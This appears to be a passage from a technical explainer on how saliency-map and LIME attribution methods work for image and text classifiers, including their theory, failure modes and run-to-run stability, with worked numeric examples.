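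$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in $f$.

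Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. With five steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the derivatives there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attribution is 0.8. The attributions should add up to 1, so the user can spot the error and increase the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, while the Distill article used 500. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so the method needs tens to hundreds of times as much computation as a plain map.

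Many different splits among the pixels add up to the same total, so a correct total doesn't prove that the split is right. Sundararajan and colleagues defended their split with a proof that no other meets certain requirements. But *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

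### How the baseline changes the map

The attributions depend on the baseline as well as on the picture. In the toy network, the derivatives stay at 1 and −3 along the whole path from a black, grey or white baseline, so only the distance from the baseline differs:

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ (0.8) | Attribution of $x_2$ (0.2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | +0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
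| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | +0.3 | +0.9 | 1.2 |
| White (1, 1) | −2 | −0.2 | +2.4 | 2.2 |

Changing the baseline from black to white reverses both signs. The score is higher when $x_2$ is dark, so $x_2$ gets a credit of −0.6 for being slightly brighter than black and 2.4 for being much darker than white. Every row is correct, but each compares the picture with a different baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, so that the attributions describe the picture and not the baseline. They add that the baseline should also contain no information, and they suggest a black image. A near-zero score isn't enough because someone could imperceptibly adjust a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photograph could contain traces of the adjustment. An image of random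 noise would also contain no information, but they note that black may show edges more cleanly, which is an argument about how the map looks, not about what the network does.

A black baseline brings back the problem of the black ball. In the Distill article, the map for a photograph of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. Any single-colour baseline is blind to its own colour, so the article compares four alternatives:

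- The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel to the end of the range farther from its current value. No pixel matches its baseline, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph.
- A blurred copy of the photograph is an intuitive picture of missing detail. It favours fine texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred.
- Uniform random noise has no such preference, but by chance some pixels will closely match their baseline and get almost no attribution.
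- Gaussian noise centred on the photograph has the same weakness. With a very wide spread, cut off at the limits of the pixel range, it becomes uniform noise.

Averaging over many random baselines removes the accidental matches but takes more computation, and the user still has to choose the kind of noise. According to the article, zero may not mean "missing" in other kinds of data either. In a medical record, a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, yet with an all-zero baseline it would get an attribution of 0. Sarpong and Commey argue that anyone who relies on a heatmap should report the baseline and other assumptions along with it.

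### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The network might depend on those scattered pixels, or its derivatives might fluctuate so sharply between nearly identical pictures that their values for any one picture mean little.

One test for fluctuations in the derivatives gradually changed a photograph's pixel values in a random direction, by a total amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every resulting picture correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel changed a great deal, even compared with the largest derivative in the whole picture.

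The function $x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ behaves in this way. It is never more than 0.01 away from a straight line with a slope of 1, but its own slope swings between 0 and 2. The average slope over nearby points is a better description of where the function is going. SmoothGrad applies this idea to pictures by averaging the gradient maps of $n$ noisy copies:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

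For the wavy function, 50 copies with $\sigma = 0.05$ typically give a slope within about 0.1 of the correct trend. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ equal to 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and they saw little change when they used more than 50 copies.

SmoothGrad therefore takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain map. It can also smooth other gradient methods, which multiplies their computation by the number of copies. Integrated gradients with 100 steps on each of 50 copies takes 5,000 forward and backward passes, while LIME by default takes 1,000 forward passes for an image.

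Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answers to compare them with. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad consistently gave more coherent maps than plain gradients or integrated gradients. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but some of the speckle could still have been real, and the researchers acknowledged that the sharpening might have other causes. They also found that adding noise to the images during training made the maps cleaner, but this produces a different network, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

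The noise can also take pixels outside their valid range. For example, a pure black pixel becomes darker than black in about half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains after smoothing to these out-of-range samples, and reports their proportion to be as high as 12.62%.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* as a variant of an earlier method called the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet. The three methods differ in what they do at a ReLU. Let $z$ be the input to the ReLU in the forward pass and $R$ the signal that arrives from above in the backward pass:

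- The plain gradient passes $R$ on if $z$ is positive.
- DeconvNet passes $R$ on if $R$ is positive.
- Guided backpropagation passes $R$ on only if both are positive.

The toy network gives three different results:

| | $z$ | $R$ | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on by $h_1$ | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Passed on by $h_2$ | −0.6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
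| Passed on by $h_3$ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Result for $x_1$ | | | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Result for $x_2$ | | | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Both pixels lower the score through $h_3$, but guided backpropagation drops that path. In absolute values, its map shows both pixels as equally bright, although the score is three times as sensitive to $x_2$ as to the other pixel. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the inability to identify negative influence a clear drawback of guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. A variant in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) also requires the derivatives of the first hidden units with respect to the pixels to be positive, which would remove $x_2$ from the map.

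Guided backpropagation drops negative signals to bring out the patterns that activated the network's higher units. It takes one forward pass and one modified backward pass. Smilkov and colleagues found that it gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, but that it often failed on pictures with a uniform background and did worst at separating two objects in one picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows that for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for the two classes are nearly identical. Even a sharp map like this can't explain why the network chose one label over the other.

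### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to show a different region for each class. It explains the score using feature maps instead of pixels. A feature map is a grid of numbers inside a convolutional network that records where in the picture the network detected a certain pattern. The maps in the last convolutional layer are coarse, but they tend to respond to meaningful patterns such as parts of objects.

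Grad-CAM first computes the derivatives of the class's logit with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$. It averages them over the $Z$ cells of each map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Take a network with two 2 by 2 feature maps and a picture with a cat at the top left and a dog at the bottom right. The first map responds to pointed ears and the second to a dog's muzzle:

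$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the derivatives of the "cat" logit are

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & -0.2 \\ -0.5 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The averages are $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.4$. The weighted sum and the final map are then

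$$0.5A^1 - 0.4A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.6 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the final ReLU, the dog's muzzle counts against "cat" as strongly as the ears count for it. The ReLU then sets the bottom right corner, where the muzzle is, to zero. The bottom left corner, where the network detected nothing, is also zero, so a viewer could easily conclude that the dog made no difference to the score.

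Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to show only the features that favour the class. Without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the object and were worse at locating it. That reason is sensible for finding the cat, but less so for explaining the score. They also describe reversing the sign of the derivatives to see the evidence against a class. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.4, and the new map is zero everywhere except a 2 at the bottom right.

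Averaging the derivatives discards information too. Multiplying each activation by its own derivative would give 3.2 at the top left and −1.5 at the bottom right, instead of 2 and −2. Nothing is lost in networks that average each of the last feature maps and feed the averages directly into a linear output layer, because the derivatives are then the same in every cell of a map. An older method called CAM works only on such networks, and Grad-CAM extends it to others.

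Grad-CAM needs little computation, since it takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the last convolutional layer, but its maps have low resolution. For VGG-16, a widely used network of the time, the map has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide. The software enlarges the map by interpolation, which gives the coloured blobs soft edges that don't show where the network's evidence ends.

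Selvaraju and colleagues recover detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the result of guided backpropagation, and they call the product Guided Grad-CAM. For a picture labelled "tiger cat", it shows the stripes as well as the region. But because the detail comes from guided backpropagation, it still lacks the negative signals which that method discards.

### From numbers to a picture

The same attributions can lead a viewer to different conclusions depending on how the software draws them, including whether it shows their signs. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a white ball on a dark background would have positive derivatives, while a dark ball on a bright background would have negative ones. They got clearer saliency maps for ImageNet photographs by taking the absolute values of the derivatives. The sign is worth keeping for a set of handwritten digits that are always white, because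 a positive derivative then indicates evidence for the class.

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the signs of the attributions when they explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. They overlaid the attributions on a grey version of the photograph, with positive values in green and negative values in red. The edges of the lesions were green and the interiors were red, which suggested to them that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A map of absolute values would have highlighted both the edges and the interiors, and a viewer would probably have concluded only that the network uses lesions.

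The map also depends on how the three colour values are combined. Suppose a pixel's attributions are +0.6 for red, −0.5 for green and −0.1 for blue. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, 0.6, so the pixel is bright. The Distill article adds the three values and then takes the absolute value of the sum, which is 0, so the pixel is black.

Clipping has an even larger effect. A few pixels often have much larger values than the rest, and if the map is scaled to the largest value, it may be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this draws about 500 pixels in the same full white, however much they differ, and makes the others visible. Without clipping, the network may seem to rely on a handful of pixels, even when the clipped map of the same values shows a whole animal.

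Blurring a finished map can turn scattered specks into a region that looks like an object. Blurring only mixes neighbouring pixels of one map, whereas SmoothGrad averages the derivatives from many noisy copies of the picture. Another common way to display attributions is to multiply them by the photograph. Black parts of the photograph then stay black even if their attributions are high, and whatever remains visible looks like a recognizable piece of the object.

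Finally, software usually scales each map to its own maximum, so brightness can't be compared between maps. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to such manipulation, but a viewer who saw only the map also couldn't tell that the network had given "boxer" almost no probability.

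### Vision transformers

Researchers developed most of these methods on convolutional networks, but many newer image classifiers are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information from different tokens through attention. The score still has a derivative with respect to every pixel, so the same formulas work for plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

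Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, include plain gradient maps among their comparison methods in tests that cover CLIP ViT-L/14. This vision transformer classifies a picture by comparing it with written labels. They also include Grad-ECLIP, a newer gradient method made for CLIP. The old settings have survived as well. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use SmoothGrad with 10% noise and 50 copies, as Smilkov and colleagues recommended eight years earlier. Their main experiments use a convolutional network, but they also produce maps for vision transformers. (Their maps mark the parts of a training picture that influenced a later prediction, which is a different use of the same calculation.)

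Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM apply less directly to vision transformers. The rule for guided backpropagation is designed for ReLUs, but vision transformers commonly use a smoother function instead. Grad-CAM needs feature maps laid out as a grid, so the user has to choose a layer and arrange its tokens to match the positions of their image patches.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that gradient methods are fast but object that they don't directly measure how image regions affect the output. They are more critical of using these methods on models that answer questions about pictures, such as Qwen2.5-VL. These models' answers depend on how the image tokens interact with the text, so Gu and colleagues consider gradients through the image part of the model an unreliable guide to what caused an answer. They make these criticisms while arguing for a rival approach, which masks regions and measures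 the change in the output.

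## What theory says the two methods measure

The examples so far show what LIME and saliency maps return for particular inputs. A proof can cover every input, but usually only for simple models or in idealized conditions.

### What LIME's coefficients converge to

As LIME draws more copies of a text, its coefficients settle on fixed values. Mardaoui and Garreau proved this for the package's default procedure without the step that selects words. The proof needs only a bounded score, and a probability is always bounded. They also derived an exact formula for the limit. It is long, but it becomes simple if the text has many distinct words and the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally. The coefficient of word $j$ is then approximately

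$$\beta_j \approx 3\Big(E[f \mid j \text{ present}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_k E[f \mid k \text{ present}]\Big)$$

where $E[f \mid j \text{ present}]$ is the classifier's average score on the copies that keep word $j$. A word gets a high coefficient if this average is well above the typical average for the other words.

The factor of 3 comes from the way LIME picks words to delete. A classifier that outputs 1 if a text contains "refund" and 0 otherwise averages 1 on copies that keep "refund". On copies that keep some other given word, it averages 2/3 rather than 1/2, because a copy that still has one particular word has probably lost fewer words than usual. The difference is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives "refund" a coefficient of 1, its full effect. The other words get 0.

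If the classifier outputs 1 only when $p$ particular words are all present, the same formula gives each of them about

$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

If a classifier outputs 1 only when a text contains every word in a given set, LIME gives each of those words a coefficient of 0.5 for a set of two words, 0.3 for three and 0.05 for ten. Deleting any one of them would change the output from 1 to 0 whatever the size of the set, so a word can have a small coefficient even when the prediction depends on it completely.

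Mardaoui and Garreau tested their theory on a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the tree is

$$\text{food} + \text{about}\cdot\text{everything} - \text{food}\cdot\text{about}\cdot\text{everything}$$

LIME explains a sum by adding the explanations of its terms, so the three terms can be handled separately. With a wide kernel and a long text, "food" gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the other two words get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. The ranking is sensible, since "food" is enough by itself. But if the review contains all three words, deleting "food" alone doesn't change the tree's output, so the 0.7 describes the tree's behaviour across many copies of the review with words deleted. The researchers ran LIME 100 times with the default settings on a Yelp review with 35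 distinct words, and the results closely matched their exact formula.

The same rule applies to larger models. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations, apart from sampling noise.

### Linear models and TF-IDF

Many older text classifiers work on TF-IDF values (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which are high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the whole collection. If word $j$ appears $m_j$ times in the text and in $N_j$ of the $N$ texts in the collection, its raw value is

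$$m_j\left(\ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1\right)$$

In a collection of 999 reviews, a single "the" has a raw value of 1 if every review contains it, and a single "superb" has a raw value of 5.6 if only nine reviews contain it. The software then divides all the values by the same number so that their squares add up to one.

Suppose a classifier multiplies the TF-IDF value $\phi_j$ of each word by a weight $\lambda_j$ and adds up the results. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that with a wide kernel, LIME's coefficient for a word in the text is about

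$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\phi_j$$

The constant is above 1 because deleting some words raises the TF-IDF values of the rest, whose squares must still add up to one. On copies that keep word $j$, its value averages about 1.225 times the original. On copies that keep a given other word, it averages 0.770 times the original, counting as 0 whenever word $j$ is missing. The constant is three times the difference between these averages, or about 1.36.

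For this model, LIME therefore gives nearly the same ranking as gradient times input, which would give $\lambda_j\phi_j$ if the TF-IDF values were the input. A plain gradient would give $\lambda_j$ and ignore how prominent the word is in the text. The formula assumes a linear score, so it fits logistic regression only roughly, because logistic regression turns the score into a probability with a nonlinear function. The formula doesn't cover a network like DistilBERT, which combines words in more complicated ways.

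Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove that a word the classifier ignores gets a coefficient of zero, and in short texts it may not, as with "film" in "not good film". For a rule that needs two words, their exact formula with a wide kernel gives every ignored word a coefficient of $-1/(d(d-1))$, where $d$ is the number of distinct words in the text. The coefficient is −0.17 for three distinct words and −0.001 for 30, so the problem mostly disappears in ordinary reviews.

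### How the kernel width can reverse a sign

Kernel width matters in long texts too. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default of 0.25 is near the point where the sign changes.

A variant of the "not good" classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose a long review contains both words, and the probability of "positive" is 0.5 without "good", 0.9 with "good" but without "not", and 0.3 with both. Then "good" lowers the probability by 0.2 when "not" is present and raises it by 0.4 when "not" is absent. A narrow kernel counts mainly copies that have lost few words, so "not" is usually still there. A wide kernel gives more weight to copies without it. In the limit of many copies, the exact formula gives:

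| Kernel width | Coefficient of "good" |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 (default) | +0.02 |
| Very wide | +0.10 |

Each of these values is the best linear fit for a different mixture of copies, so none is a mistake. But a user of the default settings would conclude that the classifier hardly uses "good". The effect doesn't appear in every model. When Mardaoui and Garreau changed the width from 0.05 to 0.35 for their small tree, the values shifted slightly and the order of the words stayed the same. They consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects, but have no principled replacement for it. A user can at least run LIME at several widths and distrust the value for any word whose sign changes.

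Their proof also gives a number of copies that guarantees coefficients close to the limit, but this number is proportional to

$$d^9 e^{10/\nu^2}$$

At the default width, the exponential alone is $e^{160}$, or about $10^{69}$. With the constants from the full theorem, guaranteeing a result within 0.1 of the limit with 95% confidence would take more than $10^{95}$ copies for a review with 29 distinct words. The package draws 5,000, which was enough for a close match in the researchers' simulations, and they saw no loss of accuracy on a review with 52 distinct words. They suspect the true dependence on $d$ is much milder. For now, the theorem gives no useful guarantee at the default width, so users have to measure how much their explanations vary from run to run.

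### Which score to differentiate

For saliency maps, the corresponding problem is the choice of score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a network's probabilities do not determine its logits. If somebody adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

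The new network gives every picture the same probabilities as the old one. But the gradient of its logit for class $c$ is $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be almost any function of the picture.

The two-pixel network from the previous section had derivatives of 1 and −3. Suppose its output is the "car" logit and a second logit, "truck", has derivatives of 0 and −3. The car map shows $x_2$ as three times as bright as $x_1$. Adding $3x_2$ to both logits changes the car derivatives to 1 and 0, so $x_2$ turns black on the map, but the network's probabilities stay the same for every picture.

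This also works on large networks. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG-19, a standard image classifier. Heatmaps computed from its logits tend to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class, while those computed from its probabilities are the same as for the original network.

The gradient of the log probability is immune to the shift:

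$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

The gradient of $\log P_c$ is the gradient of the class's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits, so anything added equally to every logit cancels. If the probability of "car" is 0.9, the derivatives in the example are 0.1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, with or without the added function. This map is arguably better than the original, because brightening $x_2$ lowers both logits equally and doesn't affect the choice between car and truck. The gradient of the probability is $P_c \nabla \log P_c$, so it gives the same picture once the software scales each map to its own maximum.

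The drawback is saturation, which shrinks these gradients as the network becomes more confident. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random traces of the training process can then easily dominate the map. Simonyan and colleagues also had a reason to choose the logit, since a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. A third option is to differentiate the difference between two logits. The shift doesn't affect this gradient, and high confidence doesn't shrink it, but the user has to name the second class, so the map explains why the network scored "car" higher than "truck", for example.

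None of these choices makes the gradient fully reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, rapid wave to the training loss (the negative log probability) barely changes the loss's value but can change its gradient a lot. SmoothGrad averages out such waves, but it can't remove a smooth function added to every logit.

It is less clear how much the shift matters for an ordinary, unaltered network. The argument proves that the probabilities don't fully determine the logit gradient, but not that the undetermined part is large in practice. The altered car network does compute something different internally, which is some reason to think a faithful explanation of it could differ too. But a user who wants to know why the network chose "car" is asking about the choice, which the added function doesn't affect.

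Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain why ordinary logit maps have so much recognizable structure when they could look like anything. They treat each logit as a measure, up to a constant, of how typical a picture is of the logit's class. On this view, the gradient of the car logit shows which changes would make a picture more typical of cars, and the map looks sensible to the extent that the network has implicitly learned what pictures of cars look like.

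They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with an 18-layer network that reached 78% accuracy. They trained some networks to match the distribution of the photographs better and one to match it worse, then replaced the pixels that each map rated least important with the picture's average colour. Networks that matched the distribution better lost less accuracy, which could mean that their maps were better or simply that the networks were more robust. To separate these explanations, a second experiment tested every map on the ordinary network. Maps from the better-matched networks were better than the ordinary network's own maps at identifying pixels that could be replaced with little loss of accuracy.

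This result counts against reading a logit map as a record of one network's decision. However, it comes from one type of network on small images, and it supports the explanation without proving it. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients, including the usual forms of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Much of the sharpness of guided backpropagation maps comes from the input image. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces that image, whichever class the user asks about. Such a network has learned nothing, so it has no meaningful decision to explain.

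The two-pixel patch $(1, 0)$, with one white and one black pixel, shows why. The network's eight filters are $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, each appearing twice, once with an output weight of +1 and once with −1.

1. In the forward pass, the ReLU turns off every filter whose product with the patch is negative. Both copies of $(1,1)$ and both copies of $(1,-1)$ stay on.
2. The plain gradient adds up these four filters, each multiplied by its output weight. The copies cancel, and the result is $(0,0)$.
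3. Guided backpropagation drops the negative output weights. It adds $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and gets $(2,0)$, which is the original patch at twice the brightness.

The result would still be $(2,0)$ for a class with the opposite output weights. With real random weights, the plain gradient doesn't cancel exactly, and Nie and colleagues show that it looks like random noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters that respond to the patch and gives each a positive weight, so their average resembles the patch, and doing this for every patch rebuilds the picture.

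Small filters make this easier. For filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. They also extend the argument to deeper random networks. DeconvNet behaves similarly when the network includes max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small area.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to trained networks, whose filters are not random. Trained filters may fail to respond to some patches, so the map recovers only part of the image and may omit some of the background. When the researchers computed maps for randomly chosen classes, using a trained VGG-16 and a photograph of a tabby cat, the guided map hardly changed, while the plain gradient map changed greatly. A clear outline of a cat in a guided map is therefore weak evidence that the network used the cat. Experiments that randomize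 the weights of trained networks test this more directly.

### Where LIME and SmoothGrad agree

With one change to the way LIME makes its copies, it gives the same answer as SmoothGrad. Instead of removing patches, let it add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, and fit a linear model with an intercept by ordinary least squares, with equal weights and no penalty. In the limit of many copies $x'$, the coefficient of pixel $j$ is its covariance with the score, divided by the variance of the noise. For Gaussian noise, a standard identity known as Stein's lemma turns this into an average derivative:

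$$\beta_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x'_j, f(x'))}{\sigma^2} = E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x')\right]$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side when it keeps the signs of the derivatives and uses the same noise and score. For the wavy function that illustrated SmoothGrad, with the same noise as before, both methods converge to a slope of 1, SmoothGrad by averaging slopes and this version of LIME by fitting a line to the scores.

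The two methods need very different amounts of computation. A 224 by 224 pixel colour picture has 150,528 values, and a regression without a penalty needs more copies of the picture than that to determine all the coefficients. SmoothGrad typically uses about 50. The equivalence also doesn't apply to the standard LIME package, which removes whole words or patches instead of adding faint noise to pixels.

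The methods can therefore be compared by where they examine the classifier:

| Method | Where it examines the classifier | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Immediately around the input | The slope |
| SmoothGrad | A cloud of noisy copies | The average slope |
| LIME for text | Copies with words removed, weighted by how many are left | The best linear fit |
| Integrated gradients | The straight path from the baseline to the input | The average slope times the distance |

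Two of these methods can disagree about a picture and each be correct about its own region. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju that for every method in a group including integrated gradients and SHAP, there is some neighbourhood where the attribution doesn't match the model. This is unsurprising for a curved function, because a straight line that fits one stretch of a curve won't fit another.

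### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a stronger result about methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output (or average output) for the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, under mild technical conditions.

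Take two models of a single pixel, with straight lines between the values shown. The baseline is black (0), and the pixel's value in the picture is 0.8:

| Pixel value | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Output of model B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Brightening the pixel a little raises the output of model A and lowers the output of model B. But every complete method gives the pixel an attribution of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both models, so the attribution doesn't show which way the output would move.

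The theorem generalizes this example. Choose any behaviour of the model near the input and any attribution value, and there is a model that has both. Suppose a user applies some rule to the attributions to decide between two possible behaviours. Let the rule's sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities that it correctly identifies each behaviour, in the worst case over all models with that behaviour. Then

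$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1, so the user has no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs easily satisfy the second assumption. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, which excludes a word feature with only two values, present and absent.

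The theorem therefore applies to integrated gradients on images. It doesn't apply to plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM, which are not complete in this sense. The plain gradient is even guaranteed to show whether the output is sensitive to a feature, if the changes are small enough. Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, which is why the theorem applies to it.

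A worst case over all models may have little bearing on networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training could add structure that makes attributions more informative, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME with Gaussian noise sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on the three image datasets every method was close to guessing.

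The image results are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. The researchers treated single pixels as features and changed them by up to 10% of their range, whereas most users of a heatmap look at whole regions. The networks were also small, with 80% accuracy on the hardest image dataset. But the experiments show that the failure isn't limited to models built as counterexamples.

Another reply is that integrated gradients was designed to measure something else. In the example, it correctly gives 0.3 as the rise in output between a black pixel and the current one. The theorem is a problem only for users who treat this number as a prediction about small changes, or who take an attribution of zero to mean that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues found the second reading in a clinical-trials study that treated values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility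 criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

Querying the model directly, as they recommend, does have a guarantee. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random queries have at least a 92% chance of finding such a change. Testing ten pixels at once, such as the pixels of a watermark, takes about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct querying is therefore practical for testing a specific suspicion but not for searching a whole photograph.

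*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem relies on a rich class of models, and argues that attribution failures on very simple functions are more surprising. It gives its own impossibility result for functions with just one group of correlated features. It also says that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward, which seems unfair because they propose querying the model. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes assigning numbers to groups of features as well as to individual features. In "not good film", one extra number for "not" and "good" together would let LIME's surrogate match the toy classifier exactly, but someone would first have to find out which words belong together.

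## How stable the explanations are

Theory gives no useful guarantee about LIME's random error at the default settings, so researchers have measured it by running LIME repeatedly on the same input. An explanation can also change when the user picks a different setting, the input changes slightly, or the developers retrain the model. Knab and colleagues point out that a user who sees two different explanations can't tell which of these causes is responsible. A plain gradient map has no random step, so the same network and picture always give the same map, but the other three causes can still change it.

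### Repeat runs of LIME

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, explained the predictions of three transformer classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) using between 1,000 and 7,000 altered copies per text. They then compared each explanation with one made from the default 5,000 copies, where 100% would mean that the two were identical:

| Texts | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
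|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts labelled for gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Descriptions of medical symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

This preliminary study varied the number of copies, so the percentages don't directly show how much two runs at the default differ. Small changes in the number of copies changed the explanations of film reviews a lot below about 4,000 copies, and much less above that. The researchers used ELI5's version of LIME, so the figures may not carry over exactly to the LIME package. They left the cause of the instability for future work.

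In later experiments, they tested stability more directly by rerunning LIME on unchanged texts. For film reviews, with 4,500 copies per run, 82% to 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five, so a rerun replaced nearly one of the five on average.

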